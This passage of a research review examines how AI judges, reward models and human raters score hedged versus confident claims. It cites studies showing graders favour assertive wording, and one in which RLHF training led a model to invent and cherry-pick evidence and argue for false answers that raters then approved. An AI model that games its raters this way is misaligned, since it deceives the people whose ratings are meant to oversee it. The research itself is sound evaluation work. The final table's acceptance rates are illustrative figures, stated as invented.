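The simplest reason to accept "probably their son" is that the chat supports it. The answer says only that Johnny is probably their son, so the possibility that he is a nephew doesn't make it wrong. Inferences that are marked as inferences can also help the reader. Ferracane and colleagues point out that circumstantial inferences are sometimes useful when a conversation is ambiguous.

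Accepting hedged inferences also encourages the model to represent its evidence honestly. Kalai and colleagues, who argue that right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing, want a model to give the most useful response that meets a required level of confidence. Suppose that level is 90% and the model is 80% confident that Johnny is the couple's son. It can't state that he is, but it may well be 90% confident that the messages make this probable. If the grader treats both wordings alike, the model can only overstate the evidence or leave the conclusion out.

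One objection is that a model could learn to add "may" to every guess, fill its answers with speculation, and still pass. The grader also has to estimate how probable a conclusion is, and Jiang and de Marneffe found that differing thresholds for "likely" were the most common cause of disagreement. A hedged claim can still do harm, since "probably diabetic" in a medical record could mislead a doctor or an insurer.

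Hedges can also get lost when other software reuses the answer. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), a study of how AI models' memory systems turn hearsay into facts, compared numerical representations of sentences' meanings. On a scale where 1 means two representations point in the same direction, "Alice is an admin" scored 0.91 against a version with "probably" and 0.90 against an equally confident paraphrase. A system that merged notes by similarity could easily treat the hedged version as a duplicate. But a simple classifier using the same kind of representation separated hedged from confident versions perfectly, so the representation still contains the hedge.

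It seems better to accept a marked inference if the source contains specific evidence for it and the hedge matches the strength of that evidence. Under this rule, "Johnny is probably their son" is acceptable, but "Betsy may be a dentist" is not, because the chat contains no specific evidence that she is one. For Peyton, whom Cameron calls "honey", "may be their daughter" is defensible but "is probably their daughter" is too strong. A benchmark could also count marked inferences separately, so that users who want none can see how many there are.

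Few grading instructions are this specific. The prompt that Zhang and colleagues gave their judges covers connecting phrases such as "In summary" and rules out "unsupported inferences", but it has no rule for hedged inferences. One judge could read "probably their son" as a supported statement about probability, and another could read it as an unsupported inference with a hedge added.

A faithfulness grader could also keep the same standard for what counts as fabrication but deduct less for a doubtful inference when the answer marks it as uncertain. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a similar rubric for honesty, which gives 1 point out of 5 to a confident answer that is entirely wrong, 2 to an unconfident answer that is entirely wrong, and 3 to "I don't know".

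All of these rules require the judge to see the hedge, but the splitting prompt in EvoTrustRAG removes it. Claimify, a claim splitter described in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), puts brackets around anything it adds that the context only implies, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". A splitter could use the same notation to preserve inferences that the answering model had marked as such.

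### What OpenAI asks of its models

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the Model Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the impact of a model's errors, along with giving users the information they need to make their own decisions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists "Express uncertainty" as a guideline, next to one about stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions when appropriate. "Do not lie", by contrast, is a user-level rule.

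These principles favour "probably their son" over the unhedged version. But a grader can't tell from a heading such as "Express uncertainty" how much evidence an inference needs, or when a model is hedging too much. A model could follow the guideline and still lose marks if the judge is biased against hedging.

### How AI judges respond to hedges

In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), Lee and colleagues tested AI judges with a benchmark called EMBER. They took 2,000 answers to factual questions that people had already marked right or wrong. GPT-4o then added phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "I am confident" without changing the answer, and people checked the results. Each judge received the question, the correct answer and one version of the model's answer. The table covers the 1,000 answers that GPT-4 originally wrote.

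| Judge | Right answers accepted, plain | Right answers accepted, hedged | Wrong answers rejected, plain | Wrong answers rejected, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 46.8% | 87.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 67.9% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 85.3% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 91.7% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 82.1% | 88.6% |

Four of the five judges rejected more right answers and more wrong ones when the answers contained a hedge. GPT-4o became much stricter, with its signal detection criterion $c$ falling from about 0.27 to −0.29. It also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, with its sensitivity $d'$ falling from about 2.4 to 1.8. GPT-4 Turbo, the fifth judge, became slightly more lenient.

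Confident phrases didn't help either. GPT-4o accepted 91.2% of the right answers that contained one, slightly fewer than when the same answers were plain. The judges mostly favored plain answers, followed by confident ones and then hedged ones. Hedging made little difference to people who graded samples of the same material. They were 87.3% accurate on plain answers and 87.0% accurate on hedged ones.

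The effect was large enough to reverse a comparison between models. Llama-3-70B chose GPT-4o's answers over those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after Lee and colleagues added hedges to GPT-4o's answers.

Some rejections are easier to defend than others. One hedge in the benchmark is "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", and a judge might reasonably treat what follows as a refusal to commit. All these judges are also out of date.

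Developers have a more direct reason to worry about reward models, which score answers during training. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) write that when such a model can judge a question, it should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one last. All five reward models they tested preferred plain wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%.

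More recent judges vary widely in how much an assertive tone affects their verdicts. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, had a model rewrite 351 pairs of answers so that the worse answer sounded more assertive and the better one less so. Afterward, 5.9% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's previously correct verdicts were wrong, compared with 68.4% for Prometheus-7B, a small model trained specifically to judge. The share was only 6% to 7% for two recent reward models. Some verdicts would probably have changed even without the rewriting, so the smallest figures may be mostly noise.

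In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (October 2026), Yin, Wu and colleagues gave judges 500 pairs in which the wrong answer was emphatic and the right answer was hedged. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest judge, chose correctly 99% of the time, and two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B, were correct 92% to 93% of the time. Warning the open models about the bias toward a confident tone raised their accuracy to about 96%. The judges did much worse when the wrong answer cited a made-up authority. Claude's accuracy was then 79% and Gemma's 51%, which is close to guessing. A faithfulness grader that has the source can at least check whether a quotation appears in it.

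The effect of a confident tone also depends on the judging method. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) found that making one answer sound more confident shifted the probability of the verdict by 4 to 11 percentage points with the baseline method, but by no more than 2 points with the most resistant one. Judges can also react to emotional tone, which is different from confidence but shouldn't decide the verdict either. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested models that return only a probability for each option, which companies have begun to offer as cheap judges. When the better answer had an emotional tone, such as anger or cheerfulness, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%.

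These experiments probably exaggerate how irrational it is to distrust a hedge. The EMBER team and Fein and colleagues put hedges on right and wrong answers alike, which makes the hedges empty by the test above. Yin and colleagues put them only on right answers, which makes them misleading. In ordinary use, hedged answers are wrong more often than unhedged ones, as the results from Sadi and colleagues show, so a judge that can't check an answer has some reason to mark a hedged one down. That reason is much weaker when the judge has the correct answer or the source.

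### Confident errors and human raters

Tone also influences people when checking takes effort. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had models perform tasks such as summarising news articles, with hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or uncertain. Crowd workers marked the errors, and the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowd workers missed more factual errors and misrepresentations of the supplied text in assertive answers than in cautious ones.

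The researchers knew the purpose of the study when they did their checks, and the instructions changed the length of the answers as well as their tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. But the crowd workers tended to give assertive answers higher overall ratings, with a correlation of 0.68, so a developer who used such ratings as a reward might train a model to sound more certain.

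This seems to conflict with the EMBER result that people ignored hedges, but those people had the correct answer to compare with, while the crowd workers in the other study had to find the errors themselves. Tone probably influences raters more when they can't easily check the claim, which is often true when the source is long.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama 2 model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, using rewards based on human ratings. People then had three minutes to decide whether an answer was right. Training raised the share of answers they approved by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points, depending on the reward, but barely changed the share that were right. Among questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, approval of its answers rose from 41% to 65% with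 one reward and from 47% to 70% with the other.

Besides learning to sound confident, the trained model selected evidence that favoured its answer, invented evidence, and argued consistently for false conclusions. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, far more than most people can read in three minutes. The model is very old, but a rater with too little time to check the source would have the same difficulty with a current model.

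### Confident wording and a lenient line

The people in the experiment by Wen and colleagues failed to notice that evidence was invented, so none of this shows that they were lenient about inference. A lenient grader would read the chat and accept "their son" because the kindergarten run seemed like enough evidence. A grader swayed by tone might accept it because it sounded certain, and reject "probably their son" on the same evidence.

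The difference affects what a model learns. If the penalty for a rejected claim equals the reward for an accepted one, including a claim raises the expected reward when its chance of acceptance exceeds 50%. The acceptance rates in the table are invented.

| Judge | Accepts "their son" | Accepts "probably their son" | Best choice for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient, dislikes hedges | 60% | 40% | State it flatly |
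| Strict, dislikes hedges | 40% | 20% | Leave it out |
| Strict, treats the hedge as a weaker claim | 40% | 80% | Hedge it |

If the judge becomes stricter but treats hedges the same way, the model goes from overstating claims to omitting them, without hedging in between. Hedging becomes the best choice only if the judge accepts hedged claims on less evidence. Strict grading could therefore produce either terse answers or carefully hedged ones, and the judge's overall rejection rate doesn't show which to expect.

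A developer can distinguish a lenient standard of support from a bias toward confident tone by adding a test claim that has no basis. Any judge with a reasonable standard should reject "Betsy is a dentist", however lenient it is about Johnny. If it accepts "Betsy is undoubtedly a dentist" more often than the plain version, it is responding to the tone. The EMBER results suggest that most of the older judges would not have shown this bias, because they penalised hedges much more than they rewarded confidence.
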